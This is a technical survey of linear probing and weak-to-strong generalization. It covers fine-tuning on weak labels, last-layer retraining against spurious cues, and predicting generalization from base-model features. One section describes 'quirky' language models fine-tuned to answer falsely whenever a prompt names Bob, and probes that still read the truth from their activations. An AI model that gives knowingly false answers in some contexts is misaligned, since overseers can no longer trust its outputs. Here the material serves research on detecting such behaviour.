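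Features can contain the information needed to separate the classes even when a probe with default settings fails to learn it from noisy labels. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) examined three image networks on 5,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10. In each network, 40 directions in the features kept at least 98.5% of the signal that separates the classes. But when 40% of the training labels were randomly wrong, a default probe overfit so badly that restricting it to fewer directions raised its accuracy by up to 36 points. Tuning a probe on all the features worked even better.

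### Fine-tuning on weak labels, then probing with correct ones

Burns and colleagues trained probes on correct labels both before and after fine-tuning a model on weak ones. The figures are averages over a subset of their language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, correct labels | 72 |
| Full fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe on correct labels | 78 |
| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82 |

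Fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the features, even though some of those labels were wrong. A linear probe did six points better after this fine-tuning than before it, which closes 60% of the gap between probing and fine-tuning on correct labels.

The student's own head, trained on the weak labels, scored noticeably less than 78% on the same features, so some of the student's mistakes came from its head. The remaining gap, from 78% to 82%, probably exists because correct labels would have improved the features further.

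A simple example shows how errors can come from the head. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the student with two separate features, the truth $f$ and the supervisor's error $e$, and the weak label is $f + e$. A head trained on weak labels gives both features a weight of 1 and reproduces every error, while a head trained on correct labels gives $e$ a weight of 0. If the student had only one feature, equal to $f + e$, no new head could separate $f$ from $e$. Because a new head did help, the real features must have contained more than the supervisor's answer.

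The final probe needs correct labels, so this is not yet a method for weak-to-strong training. Retraining the head on the same weak labels would mostly reproduce the old head, which is already a linear fit to them. Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels to make the task more linear, then applying weak-to-strong methods for probes. Such a method would need information that the weak labels lack, such as a preference for mutually consistent answers. A developer with a few correct labels could use them for the final probe, but one with many could fine-tune on them directly and expect better results.

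The six-point rise may also overstate how much the model learned from the weak labels. In the base model, a middle layer that the probes did not use might already have contained the truth in linear form. Fine-tuning would then only have carried it forward to the last layer. The comparison also did not include a model fine-tuned on the same text without weak labels.

Another OpenAI experiment suggests that such a control would matter. Before training on weak preference labels, the researchers trained the models to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, ignoring which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. Exposure to a task's text without any labels can evidently make the task easier to elicit, although the researchers did not probe the features.

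The 78% result is consistent with the feature-distortion theory, because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. Fine-tuning could still have distorted the features of unfamiliar inputs or erased features that other tasks need.

### Retraining the head after biased training

Burns and colleagues connect their result to earlier work on misleading cues. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained classifiers on data in which an irrelevant cue usually matched the correct label. In one dataset, Waterbirds, waterbirds usually appear against water backgrounds and landbirds against land backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern.

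The researchers trained the whole network on the biased data, discarded its head, and fitted a new one to held-out examples in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. The table compares the two heads on the group of examples where each did worst and on average:

| Task and misleading cue | Worst group: old head (%) | Worst group: new head (%) | Average: old head (%) | Average: new head (%) |
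|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Hair colour in portraits, gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Relation between two sentences, negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments, social groups mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually helps. On Waterbirds, the network's output for an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A new head could therefore reduce the background's influence while keeping the bird's.

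The bird features survived even when every training image followed the pattern. A network trained on such images scored only 38.4% on its worst group, but with its original head it scored 94% when the researchers placed the birds on plain grey backgrounds. Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label in training, these networks scored 0% on images whose halves belonged to different classes. A new head could still identify the harder picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but it was much worse at telling cars from trucks. The features can therefore lose information about the true class, or fail to learn it, when the cue is perfectly reliable and much simpler.

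Retraining the head also has limits on realistic data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical images it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups, but the retrained models remained susceptible to misleading cues. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a similar limit when they tried to make an ImageNet network classify objects by shape instead of texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the original network classified by shape 21% of the time. Training a new head on images without their normal textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

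In all these datasets, the cue was misleading but the labels were correct. A weak supervisor that relied on backgrounds would label a waterbird over land as a landbird. Training on that label would penalise the student for recognising the bird, which might harm the features more than training on correctly labelled but biased data. The OpenAI experiment is more direct evidence about weak labels, while the bird experiments help explain how a model can have good features but biased outputs.

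### Models trained to answer falsely in one context

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used systematically wrong labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each of 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a false rule when it mentioned Bob. For addition, the false rule was to accept the true sum with its first digit increased by one. For science questions, it was to accept any answer that appeared in the accompanying passage.

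The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of questions in Alice's contexts, then tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates a developer who can check easy answers but must rely on the probe for hard ones, where the model's output may be false. The best method used the model's activations after each of the two possible answers. Its ROC AUC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's labels and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, so it recovered about 75% of the gap between those two probes. The share recovered varied by task and was only 40% on the science questions.

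Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth in Bob's contexts, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false answers. The training examples could not prevent this because they came from Alice's contexts, where the truth and the model's answer are the same. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, and they measured this only on questions like those in the training set. A developer could apply this rule without any correct labels from Bob's contexts.

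The final layer also still contained the truth. A probe trained there on correct labels from Bob's contexts had an ROC AUC of 0.862 on the hard questions, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's contexts. As in the OpenAI experiment, a head had to be trained on correct labels to extract the truth from the features.

Most of these models had been trained with low-rank adaptation. When the researchers repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning on all but the largest model, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, versus 76% with low-rank adaptation on the same models. Averaged over all the probing methods, the difference was three points. Changing every weight may make the truth slightly harder for probes to recover, but it didn't remove it from the features.

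Half of these models' contexts came with correct answers, so training kept rewarding them for representing the truth, and the name in the prompt indicated when to ignore it. A student trained only on a weak supervisor's labels has no context in which the labels are reliably correct, so its features could lose more information about the truth.

### Predicting generalization from the base model

Measuring features before training could help a developer decide whether fine-tuning is likely to work. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this on eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They took facts that the models had learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned all the model's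 weights on some places and their new labels, without explaining the rule, and tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also give "crab" for Munich.

They did this for 70 relations, including the one between companies and the cities where they are headquartered. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a probe could predict the original answers. To make it harder for the probe to succeed by chance, they reduced the activations to the 16 directions with the most variance and tested the probe on examples it had not seen.

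Within each model, the probe's score predicted how well the new relation generalized, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across the 70 relations. Relations with fewer answers, more training examples or more familiar subjects might do well on both measures. After controlling for these factors and for how accurately the model recalled the original facts, the correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82.

Recall itself was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the probe's score. A model can thus state a fact reliably and still fail to build on it when a linear probe can't easily read that fact.

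Renaming the answers doesn't change how well a probe can separate them, so a probe trained directly on the animal names should succeed on much the same relations. If so, the strong correlation means that full fine-tuning and probing tend to succeed on the same tasks, at least when the labels are correct. One would expect this if fine-tuning mostly builds on structure that is already linear in the features.

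The labels in this experiment were arbitrary but contained no errors, since every place in Europe received the same word. The result therefore does not show that a fine-tuned student follows the truth when its labels contradict it. If the same tendency holds for weak labels, a student would readily extend whatever is linear in its features to new examples, whether that is the truth or a supervisor's error. Errors that were not linear would be less likely to spread to new examples, even if the student memorized them. All eleven models fitted their training examples perfectly, so memorizing the labels did not stop them from generalizing where the structure was linear.

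A fully fine-tuned student would then behave more like a probe than the flexible students in the earlier toy examples do, and freezing the features would filter out fewer errors. This may hold only for small training sets. Some of these relations had as few as 25 training subjects, which gives a model little chance to learn a complicated new pattern. OpenAI's students, which had far more data, soon learned errors that depended on prompt length.

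Yao and colleagues tested whether linear readability also predicts success with actual weak labels. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were models with about one billion weights. The tasks were to judge which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. The researchers also trained a probe on each checkpoint's final-layer activations, using correct labels.

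The table shows the share of variation in the students' accuracy that the probe's accuracy explained over the first 50 checkpoints. The last column gives the same figure for evaluation loss, a common measure of pretraining progress.

| Student and task | Probe accuracy ($R^2$) | Evaluation loss ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
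| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases. This is partial evidence against the idea that probes and students improve together only because later checkpoints are better at everything. But the first 50 checkpoints include a period when both accuracies rose sharply, and almost any measure of task ability would correlate with the students' accuracy during that rise. Both accuracies then levelled off and fluctuated. A developer choosing among fully trained models would need a measure that still predicts success after the accuracies level off.

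This experiment's relevance to fine-tuning is also unclear, because Yao and colleagues call their students fine-tuned but also describe them as a linear head on a frozen network. If the network was frozen, the student was itself a probe, and the correlation would be between two probes on similar features, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct ones. A strong correlation would then be much less surprising.

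### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Critics of probes as instruments often object that a probe may rely on a direction in the features that doesn't influence the model's answers. With thousands of features, such directions may not be rare. Mallen and colleagues tested random directions, using the easy questions only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Some of these directions separated true from false answers reasonably well on the hard questions in Bob's contexts. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found the model's own representation of the truth.

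This objection matters less when the probe will do the classifying. The retrained heads on Waterbirds and the 78% probe are as accurate as their test scores show, whether or not the original model used the same directions. The objection is more serious for claims about what a model knows or how it will generalize when fine-tuned.

The probe's own learning can't easily account for the rise from 72% to 78%. A probe trained on correct labels might learn some of the task on its own, but it could do so both before and after the model was fine-tuned. Burns and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned model used the direction the second probe found. The student's lower accuracy suggests that its head used that direction imperfectly at best.

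On Waterbirds, the test with grey backgrounds gives better evidence because it doesn't use a new probe. With the background removed, the original head correctly classified 94% of the birds in the class where it was less accurate, so the network must already have been using features of the bird, and the new head changed how much weight they received.

Mallen and colleagues ran causal tests on several kinds of probe. Directions computed as the difference between the average activations for true and false examples influenced the model's output far more than directions from logistic regression. Yet the two kinds of probe recovered nearly the same share of the gap, 69% and 68%, when each used a single prompt. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a probe's accuracy whether the model relies on the probe's direction.

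Mehri and Schütze tested possible explanations for the fine-tuned models' errors. For example, if a model gave Munich the label for Asia, they checked whether the probe had also ranked Asia highly for Munich. They divided the credit for each of 37,571 errors among the explanations that matched it. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. The model's own top three answers before fine-tuning accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

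The mistakes therefore matched the probe's predictions more often than chance would explain, which suggests that fine-tuning built on the same structure that the probe used. But the probe's top answers did not account for almost four fifths of the errors, and the evidence is only correlational. A stronger test would be to remove the probe's directions from the features before fine-tuning. If the model depends on those directions, generalization should get worse.
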